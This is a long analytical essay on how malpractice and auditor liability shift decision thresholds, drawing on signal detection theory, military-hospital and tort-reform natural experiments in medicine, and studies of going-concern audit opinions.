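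Suppose that one in 1,000 boys with the skateboarder's symptoms has bleeding that a scan would reveal in time. Scanning all of them produces 999 false rejections for each correct one. That is excessive if missing the bleed is less than 999 times as bad as an unneeded scan. A neurosurgeon who ticks "malpractice concerns" has told us neither the risk of bleeding nor how much worse a missed bleed is than an unneeded scan, and would tick the same box whether the scan was worthwhile or wasteful.

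Some defensive habits eventually become hard to call excessive under the law. Chan notes that the more often doctors order marginal tests, the more likely those tests are to become the legal standard of care. A later doctor who omits one then risks a finding of negligence, even if the test was never worth its cost.

Surveys are also weak evidence that liability is the cause. One remedy is to compare doctors' fears with what they actually order. I.M. Matters' *Fear of malpractice suits prompts more tests, emergency department referrals* (2013) reports a study that did this, in which office-based physicians who worried more about malpractice ordered more imaging for headache and lower back pain. This is better evidence than doctors' recollections, but an anxious doctor might both fear lawsuits and order more scans, and might order those scans even in a country without malpractice suits.

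Evidence is mixed on whether doctors who have been sued behave more defensively, as might be expected if liability itself were the cause. Chan reports that Studdert and colleagues found that defensive practice was correlated with doctors' low confidence in their insurance but not with their own malpractice experience. The Office found no significant relationship between past suits and answers to written cases among 835 New Jersey doctors. In Jordan, having been sued was associated with a score about 4.9 points higher on a scale from 10 to 50. Personal experience may matter little if doctors learn from their colleagues to fear lawsuits. In the Turkish survey, 16.4% had been involved in a malpractice suit, and 78.1% knew a colleague who had.

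Doctors also protect themselves from things other than lawsuits. Baungaard, Skovvang and colleagues (2022) note in *How defensive medicine is defined in European medical literature* that European researchers often use the term "defensive medicine", even though most European countries have no-fault systems, which compensate patients without proof of a doctor's negligence. Complaints and damage to reputation could also lead doctors to practise defensively. According to the MPS Foundation, at least 1,000 articles have been published on defensive medicine, and its existence is still disputed.

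### Experiments with rewards and fines

In a laboratory, researchers can set the cost ratio themselves and know which items are faulty. David Green and John Swets described the classic experiments in their 1966 textbook *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. In a typical one, a listener hears a burst of noise and decides whether it contains a faint tone, winning or losing small sums for right and wrong answers. When the fine for missing a tone goes up, listeners report more tones, including some that are not there, but their ability to tell a tone from noise stays about the same. They move their cut-off in the direction the theory predicts, but usually not far enough when the most profitable cut-off is extreme.

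In a 1998 study of visual categories, Todd Maddox and Corey Bohil found that people adjusted less well to unequal payoffs than to one category being more common. They proposed that people give up some money to be right more often.

In the worked example of 1,000 items, 100 of them faulty, with a separation of 1.5, a penalty that raises the cost ratio from 1 to 10 should move the cut-off from 2.21 to 0.68. A reviewer who leaves the cut-off at 2.21 makes about 12 false rejections and misses 76 defects, one who moves it halfway makes about 67 and misses 48, and one who moves it fully makes about 223 and misses 21. Compared with no adjustment, moving halfway therefore adds about two false rejections for each further defect caught, and moving fully adds nearly four. Partial adjustment protects sound items if the penalty is too high, but lets too many defects through if the penalty is right.

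The participants in such experiments are often students, who judge hundreds of items for small stakes and may learn at once whether each answer was right, whereas a lawsuit comes long after the decision. The experiments are good evidence that a penalty can move the cut-off without improving discrimination, but they cannot show how far a rare and frightening lawsuit moves a doctor. Participants also can do little to get better evidence, while a doctor can ask for a second opinion, so the experiments leave out one of the main ways liability might do some good.

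### When the penalty changes how the evidence looks

Allen Blay's *Independence Threats, Litigation Risk, and the Auditor's Decision Process* (2005) gave auditors information about a hypothetical company that might go out of business, and varied the pressure on them. Auditors who faced a high risk of a lawsuit read the information as a worse sign for the company than other auditors did, and they proposed modified reports more often. Auditors who feared losing the client read it as a better sign and were more likely to propose a clean report. In both cases, the pressure changed the report by changing how the auditors read the evidence.

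In the threshold formula, the costs change only the threshold, but in Blay's experiment they appear to have affected the estimated probability of failure as well, so an auditor can count the risk of a lawsuit twice.

Suppose an auditor's cost ratio is 4, so the threshold for a warning is 20%, and the evidence supports a 15% chance that a company will fail. The auditor should issue a clean report. If fear of a lawsuit makes the evidence look worse and doubles the perceived odds of failure, the auditor's estimate rises to 26% and the auditor issues a warning. Doubling the cost ratio to 8 would have the same effect, because it would lower the threshold to about 11%.

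An observer who saw only the reports could not tell whether an auditor had a distorted estimate or a lower threshold. The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct the auditor, because an auditor with a distorted estimate sincerely believes that the company is in trouble and would cite the evidence as the reason. The cardiologists who thought the woman who fainted needed a hospital bed may also have sincerely believed a distorted estimate. The distortion also harms readers who rely on the auditor's account of the risk and set their own thresholds. If it is stronger for some companies than for others with equally good prospects, it reduces discrimination too.

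Blay's company was hypothetical and had no later outcome, so the experiment does not show whether the extra modified reports were false rejections. A written case also leaves out the conversations with partners and clients that are part of a real audit. Random assignment makes the experiment good evidence about the direction of the effect and how it works, but the size of the effect in real audits could be quite different.

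### Judging the decision or the result

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, having to justify how one reached a judgment, from outcome accountability, having to answer for how it turned out. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared the two in experiments published in 1996 and found that process accountability led to better judgments. In their 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock also concluded that process accountability tends to make people weigh evidence more evenly, whereas outcome accountability can make them cling to a course they have already chosen. If reviewers respond this way, process accountability ought to improve their discrimination, while a penalty for bad results may only move their threshold.

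In negligence cases, courts are supposed to judge how a decision was made, but a case usually reaches court only after something has gone wrong. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated the same medical decision as worse when they learned it had turned out badly. A reviewer who expects jurors to reason this way has less to gain from a careful process and more to gain from avoiding a bad result.

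Audit firms can also use hindsight to judge caution excessive. Joseph Brazel and colleagues reported in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism* (2016) that evaluators penalised auditors who had been appropriately sceptical but had found no misstatement. Auditors who expect such penalties have a reason to investigate less, even though a court would punish them for investigating too little.

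### How mock jurors assign blame

Auditors' legal risk depends partly on how jurors judge an auditor who gave no warning before a company failed. An American accounting standard that took effect in 2016 requires managers to assess whether their company can stay in business and to disclose any substantial doubt. Sears, the department-store group, made such a disclosure, but its auditor, Deloitte, issued a standard clean opinion, and Sears later filed for bankruptcy.

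Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors* describes two experiments in which Joel Owens and colleagues asked mock jurors to judge auditors in cases like this. The jurors blamed the auditor more when managers had disclosed doubt, reasoning that the auditor should then have foreseen the failure. Even when managers had disclosed nothing, jurors blamed the auditor more under the new standard than under the old rules.

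Owens and colleagues also tested the effect of including a critical audit matter, a passage in which the auditor describes an especially difficult part of the audit. Jurors were less likely to blame an auditor who had included one about the company's survival, because they believed the auditor had taken the necessary steps. An auditor can therefore get some legal protection from this milder warning without issuing a going-concern opinion, which may frighten lenders. This gives auditors a reason to add such passages even if they have not examined the company more closely.

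Because mock jurors usually read a short summary rather than hear weeks of testimony, studies of them are better at showing which facts increase blame than at predicting verdicts or damages. Both experiments also concerned auditors who missed a failure, so they cannot show how jurors would treat an auditor whose needless warning had ruined a sound company.

Peecher and Zhou (2025) argue in *Why Auditors Need to Think Like Litigators for Risk Management* that auditors systematically underestimate their legal risk because they assume that following the standards will protect them. Plaintiffs' lawyers prefer a simple, emotional case, for example that the company lost millions and the auditor should have caught the problem, while the defence has to teach jurors how an audit works. The trial's location also matters because jurors may favour a local company over an outside firm.

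If this is right, auditors underestimate their risk of a lawsuit, whereas the New York doctors overestimated theirs. Under the threshold formula, with wealth at risk equal to 50 times the cost of a false rejection, an auditor who believes that 5% of missed failures lead to a lawsuit has a threshold of 29%. If the true figure is 20%, the threshold should be 9.1%.

Peecher and Zhou base their claim on interviews with 39 attorneys, trial consultants, expert witnesses and others who work on audit lawsuits. The interviewees average 31 years' experience, but they mostly see audits that ended in a dispute. To measure the error, researchers would have to compare auditors' own estimates with the record of claims, as the New York researchers did with doctors.

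## Natural experiments in medicine

To measure the effect of liability, rather than doctors' beliefs about it, researchers need to compare similar patients whose doctors face different legal risks for reasons that neither the patients nor the doctors chose. Economists call this a natural experiment. The best one in medicine comes from the American armed forces, where some patients cannot sue. State legislatures have created others by changing the rules for lawsuits.

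### Soldiers, their families and the right to sue

In *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court ruled that members of the armed forces cannot sue the government for injuries that arise from their service, and courts apply the rule to medical care. *The Feres Doctrine, Part II* (2025) describes an Air Force officer who received negligent prenatal care at a base hospital and whose child was born with catastrophic injuries. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the rule also barred the child's claim. Since 2020 service members have been able to ask the Defense Department for compensation, but they still cannot sue.

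The bar on lawsuits covers only active-duty patients treated at military hospitals. Their spouses and children can sue over care in the same wards, and so can anyone the military sends to a civilian hospital.

| | Military hospital | Civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Active-duty patient** | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| **Dependent or retiree** | Can sue | Can sue |

Frakes and Gruber used records of about 2.45 million hospital stays between 2003 and 2013. They compared the gap between soldiers and other patients at military hospitals, where only the soldiers cannot sue, with the same gap at civilian hospitals, where everyone can. Simpler comparisons would mislead, because soldiers are younger and fitter than their families and military hospitals differ from civilian ones in many ways besides liability.

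Patients also have some choice of hospital, and the sickest may go to civilian ones. To account for this, Frakes and Gruber used patients' distance from a base hospital to predict where they would go. Those distances changed during the study because 15 military hospitals closed, most of them keeping only a clinic. Among people who had lived within 40 miles of a base hospital, a closure cut the chance of treatment at any military hospital by 23%. Closures therefore moved some soldiers to civilian hospitals, which gave them a right to sue that they had not chosen. In the affected areas, the intensity of soldiers' care rose by about 3.5% relative to that of other patients, at the same time as this move.

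Intensity is a score for the resources that a hospital stay uses. In one version of the main estimate, soldiers received care about 3.5% more intensive than similar dependents at civilian hospitals, but about 1.4% less intensive at military hospitals. The difference, 4.9%, is the estimated reduction in intensity due to immunity, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points either way. Excluding either injuries or people who moved house leaves the estimate close to 5%. Other tests change it more. Estimates range from 1.6% to 4.3% for urgent conditions, such as those for which patients are admitted as often on weekends as on weekdays, and from 4.5% to 13.7% when children and older patients are included.

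Most of the reduction was in diagnosis. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the study, *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), reports that patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing. These were mostly scans, X-rays and endoscopies, and the count excluded childbirth. This fits the threshold model, but the records do not show how many of the extra tests given to patients who could sue were false rejections.

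Frakes and Gruber call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. Soldiers differ from their families in ways that might matter more at one kind of hospital than the other, although the characteristics in the records (age, diagnosis, other illnesses and rank) predicted almost the same gap between the two groups at both kinds. Military doctors are also more likely than other doctors to earn a salary, so they may earn nothing extra from ordering another test. Doctors who charge for each test might respond differently to liability.

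Even the liability in this study was mild, because a dependent who sues over care at a base hospital sues the government, and federal law protects military doctors from paying damages themselves. A claim can still bring an investigation and a mark on the doctor's record. The 5% therefore measures the effect of removing a threat mostly to reputation and peace of mind. It may understate that effect if doctors on base form one set of habits for all their patients, since the dependents would then receive less defensive care too.

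### How much harm could the study have missed?

Frakes and Gruber looked at deaths, unplanned readmissions and safety incidents such as hospital infections, and found "no measurable negative effect on patient outcomes". The NBER summary, however, calls the outcome results "not dispositive".

Deaths were rare in this young population. Of every 10,000 patients, 47 died within 90 days and 84 within a year. Even if the study could have compared soldiers and other patients directly, with half of each group at military hospitals and the same death rate everywhere, the margin of error on the effect of immunity would have been about 3.5 deaths per 10,000 stays. The actual margin must have been wider, because the study had to rely on distance and closures, which use only part of the variation.

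That leaves room for a harm large enough to matter. If a stay costs $10,000, a 5% saving comes to $5 million over 10,000 stays. American regulators usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a single extra death per 10,000 stays would cancel the saving, and no study of this size could detect it. The data are equally compatible with immunity saving a few lives, since needless tests can lead to needless treatment. They do rule out a large effect. If the missing 22% of tests had often caught serious disease, deaths would probably have risen detectably.

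Unplanned readmissions are more common, at about 4 per 100 patients, so they give a more sensitive test. But they are a less precise measure of what a reviewer missed, because a tumour that a scan would have shown may not bring the patient back to hospital within 30 days.

### Why immunity increased Caesareans

The standard account of defensive medicine has most often predicted needless surgery in childbirth. Frakes and Gruber (2020), in *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, applied the same design to births in the military system and also compared different births to the same mother. Immunity raised the rate of Caesarean sections by about 4% and increased the intensity of treatment generally. They again found no measurable harm to patients and again called the evidence suggestive.

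A needless scan rarely injures anyone, but a patient can sue over a needless operation. Gruber told MIT News that doctors who worry about "errors of commission" may treat patients less. For surgery, liability can increase the doctor's penalty for a needless operation (a false rejection, in a reviewer's terms) more than the penalty for failing to treat a condition (a missed defect).

Suppose a woman's labour is going slowly, and the chance of an injury that leads to a claim is 3 in 1,000 with surgery and 2 in 1,000 without it. If a claim costs the doctor the equivalent of $100,000, liability adds $300 to the expected cost of operating and $200 to the expected cost of waiting. Removing liability therefore makes surgery $100 more attractive relative to waiting, and the doctor may then operate because it is quicker than a long labour.

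In *First Do No Harm?* (2006; journal version 2008), Currie and MacLeod built a general model of how liability affects the use of medical procedures. In the model, more liability reduces the use of a procedure if errors are more likely with it than without it, and increases its use if they are less likely. They tested the model on American birth certificates from 1989 to 2001, a period in which 25 states changed their liability laws.

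Two kinds of reform mattered most. Caps on non-economic damages reduce liability by limiting what a jury can award for pain and suffering. The effect of reforming joint and several liability is less obvious. Under the traditional rule, a plaintiff could collect the whole award from any defendant who shared the blame, usually the one with the most money. The reforms allowed this only for defendants who bore at least half the blame. Currie and MacLeod argued that doctors would then bear more of the liability for their own mistakes, because plaintiffs could no longer make the hospital pay for them.

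Caps on damages raised the rate of Caesareans by about 5%, and the reform of joint and several liability lowered it by about 7%. Preventable complications of labour, such as excessive bleeding, rose 6% with caps and fell 13% with the liability reform. Complications that a doctor can't prevent at the delivery, such as a breech position, did not change. Neither reform affected the share of babies with a low APGAR score, a quick rating of a newborn's condition.

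These results are the clearest challenge in medicine to the prediction that liability mainly causes false rejections. Where doctors faced more liability for their own mistakes, they did fewer operations and their patients had fewer complications, so both kinds of error seem to have fallen together. The explanation is that many of the marginal Caesareans were not defensive. Currie and MacLeod note that the fee for a Caesarean was about double that for a normal delivery, and liability weakened that incentive.

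The timing of doctors' responses is evidence that the reforms caused them. State courts struck down some of the reforms, which changed the rules even for births that had already happened, whereas a new law applies only to later births. Doctors should therefore react before a court strikes down a law but not before a new one takes effect, and Currie and MacLeod found this pattern. The weak point is their interpretation of joint and several liability reform. Other researchers classify it as a reduction in liability, and if they are right, two reductions in liability had opposite effects and the model does not explain why. States also tended to pass this reform together with caps on non-economic damages, which makes the effects hard to separate. When Currie and MacLeod estimated the effect of the caps alone, the results changed.

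Other studies of births disagree about the size of the effect and sometimes about its direction. Dubay, Kaestner and Waidmann (1999), in *The impact of malpractice fears on cesarean section rates*, found that a higher risk of claims led to more Caesareans without any benefit to infants, and estimated that a cap on total damages would cut the number by 3%. Frakes (2012) used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and found that caps had no sizeable effect on Caesareans, though doctors did fewer episiotomies, the surgical cuts that widen the birth opening. Safrin (2018), in *The C-Section Epidemic*, compared national rates and found that women in states with caps were no less likely to have a Caesarean than women elsewhere. Her comparison is simpler than the others, and states with and without caps differ in many ways, but it counts against the claim that lawsuits are the main reason one in three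 American babies is born by Caesarean.

*Public and Private Options in Practice* (Frakes, Gruber and Justicz, 2023) returned to births in the military system to compare care on and off base. Care off base used slightly more resources and had notably better outcomes. Because the study compared public and private hospitals, it does not isolate the effect of liability, and most of the difference may come from skill or equipment. It does show that a little extra care can accompany better outcomes, which is relevant when a liability study finds extra care and no benefit.

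### Caps on damages

Before the military studies, the main evidence for defensive medicine came from heart patients. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Kessler and McClellan studied elderly patients on Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. According to a later Hoover Institution chapter, the sample covered new heart attacks and a milder form of the same disease, and the study examined liability reforms that states adopted between 1985 and 1990. Reforms that directly limited liability, such as caps on damages, reduced medical spending by 5% to 9% without substantial effects on deaths or complications.

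This result strongly influenced the debate about tort reform (changes to the law that make it harder to sue or limit what plaintiffs can win), since saving 5% to 9% on all care would be an enormous sum. But it looks too large beside the military evidence. A cap removes only part of a doctor's liability, while military immunity removes all of it and saved about 5%. The two settings do differ, because elderly people with heart disease offer far more occasions for an extra test than young soldiers do, and military doctors faced less liability to begin with.

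Later work points to a smaller effect. Paik, Black and Hyman (2017), in *Damage caps and defensive medicine, revisited*, studied nine states that adopted caps between 2002 and 2005. Medicare spending on hospital care did not change significantly, and spending on doctors and outpatient services rose by about 4%. They also examined the caps of the 1980s, the period that Kessler and McClellan had studied, and found no fall in spending after adoption.

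In *Damage Caps and Defensive Medicine* (2019), Moghtaderi, Farmer and Black followed individual Medicare patients, which let them control for each patient's characteristics. They chose decisions that fear of lawsuits ought to affect. After states adopted damage caps, rates of the main imaging tests rose, as did spending on laboratory tests and radiology. Rates of heart procedures such as stents and bypass surgery did not rise and probably fell. The researchers found no evidence that caps affected deaths.

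A study of heart doctors may help explain the mixed results. Farmer and colleagues (2018) found that after a cap on damages, doctors were 24% less likely to begin with an angiogram, which requires threading a tube into the heart's arteries, and appeared to use more stress tests, which are safer but less certain. They also sent fewer patients for an angiogram after a stress test. Doctors who are less afraid of being sued may accept more uncertainty about a diagnosis. This change is hard to see in total spending, which combines a cheaper test that became more common with an expensive one that became rarer.

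Caps on damages probably also have little effect on doctors because claims rarely cost them money. Currie and MacLeod point out that insurers rarely charge a doctor more after a claim, and that claims seldom exceed the doctor's cover. Claims do take up doctors' time, distress them and harm their reputations, and insurers must report every payment made on a doctor's behalf to a national database that hospitals can search. A cap reduces these harms only if it discourages patients from suing.

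Suppose a doctor gives a needless test a weight of 1 and a missed disease a weight of 20, with 5 for concern for the patient and 15 for the risk of a lawsuit. The doctor will then order the test when the probability of disease is above 1/21, or 4.8%. If a cap on damages reduces the lawsuit weight by a fifth, this threshold rises to 5.6%. If the doctor is immune from lawsuits, it rises to 16.7%. Patients whose risk falls between 4.8% and 5.6% may be too few for the effect of the cap to show up in a study of Medicare bills.

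Some researchers have therefore stopped using caps to measure liability. *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*, a study of patients who had fainted, notes that most earlier work relied on state reforms and produced inconsistent results. It instead uses the rate at which patients make claims. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* does the same for emergency departments between 2008 and 2017, and reports that hospitals admitted more low-risk patients in states and years with more claims. However, admission and claims rates both fell over the decade, so the association could reflect a general move towards sending such patients home that coincided with a fall in lawsuits. Unlike a hospital closure, the number of claims in a state also depends partly on how its doctors practise.

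The best evidence that caps on malpractice damages reduce waste concerns a common and inexpensive treatment, antibiotics. *Do doctors prescribe antibiotics out of fear of malpractice?* (Panthöfer, 2022) analyzed more than half a million outpatient visits between 1993 and 2011 and found that doctors were 6% less likely to prescribe antibiotics after a state adopted a cap. Hospital stays for conditions that antibiotics might have prevented did not rise. The study has some evidence on both overprescribing and underprescribing, and the prescriptions doctors stopped writing seem to have been mostly unnecessary.

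### Changing the standard instead of the penalty

Caps on damages change how much a doctor loses after a finding of negligence, but a state can also change what counts as negligence. American courts traditionally judged doctors by the customs of doctors in their own area. Over several decades, many states replaced the local standard with a national one.

Frakes (2013) found in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* that after a state adopted the national standard, the gap between its rates of various treatments and tests and the national rates shrank by 30% to 50%. If a state's doctors had performed an operation on 10% of eligible patients and the national figure was 20%, a change of this size would bring the state's rate to between 13% and 15%. A state at 30% would fall to between 25% and 27%. The same legal change thus led to more treatment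 in some states and less in others, and Frakes found no accompanying change in patients' health.

A higher penalty alone cannot explain this pattern. Doctors seem to have moved towards whatever care the law treated as adequate, which protects them from a finding of negligence whether it means doing more or doing less. They can therefore show restraint even under a strict penalty if the legal standard is restrained.

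Lowering the legal standard that doctors must meet has had less effect on excess caution. Texas, Georgia and South Carolina changed their laws so that patients who sue over emergency care must prove gross negligence, which is far worse than ordinary carelessness. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (Waxman et al., 2014) examined about 3.9 million Medicare emergency department visits and found no reduction in advanced scans or hospital admissions in any of the three states. Charges per visit fell by 3.6% in Georgia but not in the other two. Emergency doctors may not have trusted the new protection, or may have kept doing what they had learned to consider good medicine.

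A guideline safe harbour goes further by letting doctors know in advance that they can use a recognised clinical guideline as a defence in court if they follow it. Maine tried this in the 1990s in four specialties, including emergency medicine and obstetrics. Doctors hardly ever used the defence, and state regulators later reported no measurable effect on lawsuits or premiums. Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 malpractice claims in Oregon and judged that a safe harbour would have changed the result in the doctor's favour in only about 1% of them. Many claims concern a slip in carrying out treatment, or a situation that no guideline covers. A safe harbour might still reassure doctors who overestimate their risk, but there was little sign of this in Maine.

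The standard is changing again. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law influence American judges, approved a new restatement of malpractice law. It gives courts more room to find a common practice inadequate and to consider guidelines as evidence. Doctors who now protect themselves by doing what their colleagues do would have to think more about whether the practice is sound. No court has applied the restatement long enough to show whether doctors will do this.

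### What happens to missed defects

The studies most favourable to liability concern mistakes in treatment. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that after five states adopted caps in the mid-2000s, preventable harm to hospital patients, such as infections and objects left in the body after surgery, became more common relative to states without new caps. Currie and MacLeod's preventable complications are similar. Doctors and hospitals apparently took less care when the threat of a lawsuit weakened.

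These are failures in carrying out a task, though, rather than in judging a case. A surgeon who counts the sponges twice prevents an injury without rejecting anything sound, so there is no tradeoff between the two errors. This fits the model in which effort improves the reviewer's evidence better than the model in which only the threshold moves. For diagnosis, where the tradeoff does exist, the evidence of benefit is much weaker. Soldiers who could not sue had 22% fewer tests and no measurable increase in deaths, and there was no surge in hospital admissions among patients who went without antibiotics.

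*Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) is a partial exception. Quality seemed to improve where a new standard required better care than local doctors had been giving. It did not deteriorate where the new standard accepted worse care, or where a state capped damages. Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* and concluded that greater liability was generally not associated with better care. Their review appeared before Zabinski and Black's paper, which would have slightly weakened that conclusion.

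Doctors may nonetheless be right to think that extra care protects them. Jena and colleagues (2015) found that among internists in Florida hospitals, those who spent the most, about $39,000 per admission, had a 0.3% chance of a claim in the following year, compared with 1.5% for those who spent the least, about $20,000. The doctors who spent more may have missed fewer diseases, or their patients may have been more satisfied, or less ready to blame a doctor who had visibly tried everything. Of these, only missing fewer diseases would be the kind of benefit that supporters of liability hope for.

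Deaths and readmissions can't show which it was, because most missed diagnoses cause neither during the follow-up period. A better test would count how many patients sent home without a scan were diagnosed with the disease in the next year or two, and compare those who could sue with those who could not. The military records include both groups and cover many of the patients for years.

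## Going-concern opinions under stronger and weaker liability

Audit research has the follow-up data that the medical studies lack. Bankruptcy filings are public, so anyone can check whether a bankrupt company's last audit report contained a warning. Researchers can therefore count both the bankruptcies that auditors failed to warn about and the companies that survived after a warning, and see how both numbers change with auditors' legal risk.

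### How an auditor reaches the opinion

Going-concern doubts come up at the end of an audit and can arise even when the company's accounts are accurate. American auditors look for signs that the company may not last another year, such as repeated losses, a loan in default or the departure of a main customer. If they find any, they ask the managers how they intend to get through the year and judge whether the plan is realistic. A plan to borrow counts for little if no bank has agreed to lend. An auditor who still has substantial doubt adds a paragraph to the report explaining why. According to *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives*, the auditing rules of the period did not define "substantial doubt", so auditors had considerable freedom to choose a threshold.

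A going-concern opinion can seriously damage a company. Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams found in 2010 that share prices fell when companies first disclosed one. Some loan contracts treat the opinion as a breach, which lets the lender demand repayment when the company is least able to pay. Suppliers may start asking for cash in advance. *There's No Place Like Home* (Blay, Moon and Paterson, 2016) mentions the fear of a self-fulfilling prophecy as one reason auditors hesitate to issue the opinion.

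### What the error rates measure

Research published between 1989 and 2006 found a Type I error rate of about 90% and a Type II rate of about 50%. That is, nine in ten companies that received a going-concern opinion did not file for bankruptcy within a year, and half of the companies that did file had received no warning. Blay and colleagues found much the same in a later period. They examined 19,504 audit reports from 2002 to 2011 on distressed companies, meaning those with a loss or with more cash going out of their operations than coming in. The Type I rate was 89.9% and the Type II rate 47.1%. Their percentages imply roughly these numbers:

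| | No bankruptcy within a year | Bankruptcy within a year |
|---|---|---|
| **First going-concern opinion** | 1,646 | 185 |
| **No opinion** | 17,508 | 165 |

The 89.9% is the share of warnings that went to companies that survived (1,646 of 1,831). Only 8.6% of the surviving companies received a warning (1,646 of 19,154), which is the false-rejection rate as used in the worked examples of reviewers' thresholds. The 89.9% is so high mainly because bankruptcy is rare, even among distressed companies. Auditors did distinguish between the companies to some extent, since about 10% of those they warned about went bankrupt, compared with 0.9% of the others.

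If the average company that received a warning had a 10% risk of bankruptcy, the least risky of them must have had a lower risk. So if auditors estimated risk accurately and bankruptcy was the only failure that mattered, their threshold for issuing a warning was below 10%. That implies they treated a missed failure as more than nine times as bad as a needless warning.

A warning can be justified, though, even if the company doesn't file for bankruptcy within a year. If an auditor correctly judges that each of ten companies has a 30% risk of failing, about seven will probably survive, but all ten warnings may have been sensible. A company can also fail without filing. It may close down, sell itself for very little, or persuade its creditors to accept less than it owes them, which large companies are better placed to do. Others file just after the year ends. Sometimes the warning itself may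 lead managers to cut spending or shareholders to put in more money, and if the company survives as a result, the correct warning counts as a Type I error.

For these reasons, the level of the Type I rate is weak evidence of whether auditors are too cautious. Changes in the two rates are more useful. If auditors warn more when their legal risk rises, and the extra warnings go to companies that would otherwise have failed without one, the extra caution has had some benefit.

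### Two states that cut auditors' liability

Federal securities law deals with fraud, while states handle ordinary carelessness by auditors. The states have disagreed for decades about which outsiders may sue. In 1931 a New York court led by Benjamin Cardozo protected auditors from most claims by people who were not their clients. By contrast, in 1983 the New Jersey Supreme Court allowed negligence claims by anyone the auditor could reasonably have foreseen would receive the accounts for routine business purposes.

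Two large states later reversed course. In 1992 the California Supreme Court sharply narrowed the group of outsiders who could sue auditors, in a case that investors in Osborne Computer had brought against its auditor, Arthur Young. New Jersey's legislature made a similar change in 1995.

Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, used cuts in auditor liability in California and New Jersey as natural experiments. After the cuts, auditors became significantly less likely to issue modified opinions to companies in those two states, relative to companies in other states over the same period. Across the country, distressed companies were also more likely to receive a going-concern opinion if they came from a state with high liability.

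This is good evidence that liability affects how often auditors warn. A recession or a change in national auditing rules would have affected the other states too, so neither can easily explain the result. But two states is a small sample, and something else may have changed in either of them at the same time. A fall in warnings also might mean either that fewer healthy companies were harmed by needless warnings or that more companies collapsed without notice.

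Liability seems to affect other parts of auditors' work too. In *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, Gaver, Paterson and Pacini studied the reserves that private insurers set aside for future claims, using 3,107 observations from 1993 to 2004. They expected auditors to demand more cautious accounts in states where outsiders could sue more easily, and reported the first evidence that state liability standards affect what auditors do.

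The effect of state law is harder to find among smaller audit firms. Blay and colleagues found no significant relation between these firms' going-concern opinions and a measure of auditors' liability to outsiders in each state. The working paper on judges' ideology also found no significant relation for smaller firms, but it found that the largest firms warned more often in states with joint and several liability, where a plaintiff can collect the whole award from any one defendant. That makes sense, because such a firm is usually the defendant with the most money left after a company fails. But this result was not statistically significant in two of the three comparisons that matched the large firms' clients with similar clients of smaller firms.

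### Judges as a source of legal risk

Most lawsuits by investors go to federal courts, where the law on paper is the same across the country but the judges differ. Researchers have long found that judges appointed by Democratic presidents are more sympathetic to plaintiffs than those appointed by Republicans. Huang, Hui and Li (2019), in *Federal Judge Ideology*, turned this into a measure of legal risk. An appeal goes to a panel of three judges chosen at random from the regional court, or circuit, so one can calculate the probability that Democratic appointees will be in the majority. If a circuit has y judges and x of them are Democratic appointees, the probability is:

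$$\frac{\binom{x}{3} + \binom{x}{2}(y - x)}{\binom{y}{3}}$$

In a circuit with 12 judges, 5 of them Democratic appointees, a randomly selected three-judge panel has a 36% chance of having a majority of Democratic appointees. If a Democratic president replaces two Republican appointees, the chance rises to 64%. Companies in a circuit at the upper quartile of this measure were 33.5% more likely to face a securities class action than those in a circuit at the lower quartile. The measure is useful because presidents choose judges for reasons that have little to do with the finances of local companies.

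*Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* is a 2018 working paper that applies the measure to audit reports. Gu, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Federal judge ideology and the going-concern reporting incentives*, published a later version. The working paper covers 17,073 annual reports by 5,134 distressed companies between 2001 and 2014. About 7% of them carried a first going-concern opinion. The researchers separated clients of the largest audit firms, the Big 4, from clients of smaller firms. (They counted Arthur Andersen, which collapsed in 2002, among the largest.)

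Among clients of the smaller firms, 10% of reports carried a first warning. A one-standard-deviation increase in the judges' liberality raised the probability of a warning by 0.88 percentage points. The Big 4 did not change their reporting significantly. The paper suggests that they already faced a high risk of lawsuits everywhere, so more sympathetic judges added little. The auditor's threshold formula also predicts a smaller effect when the risk is already high.

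The next question is what happened to errors. In their introduction, the authors compare missed failures only between large and small audit firms and find no significant difference. Their regression tables give the more useful comparison, which is how each group's errors changed as legal risk rose:

| Clients of | False rejections (Type I) | Missed failures (Type II) |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller firms** | 4.44 (significant) | 0.22 (not significant) |
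| **Big 4** | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

Each number is the estimated effect, in percentage points of all clients, of moving from a circuit where Democratic appointees never hold the majority to one where they always do. Smaller firms made more false rejections as legal risk rose. Their missed failures did not fall, and the estimated effect is slightly positive.

For the same typical increase as before, false rejections by smaller firms rise by about 0.80 percentage points, about nine-tenths of the extra warnings. Missed failures rise by 0.04 points, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.02 to a rise of 0.10. Even if missed failures fell by 0.02 points, there would be more than 30 extra false rejections for each extra failure caught. These results easily meet the prediction that liability raises the number of false rejections more than it lowers the number of missed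 defects.

The result is less certain when errors are measured as rates rather than as shares of all clients. Only about 1.5% of the smaller firms' distressed clients in Blay and colleagues' data went bankrupt, so a fall of 0.02 points in missed failures, as a share of all clients, would lower the miss rate by about 1.6 points, more than the 0.8-point rise in the false-rejection rate. These conversions are rough because the estimates describe a client with average characteristics, and few such clients go bankrupt. The best estimate still shows no benefit by either measure.

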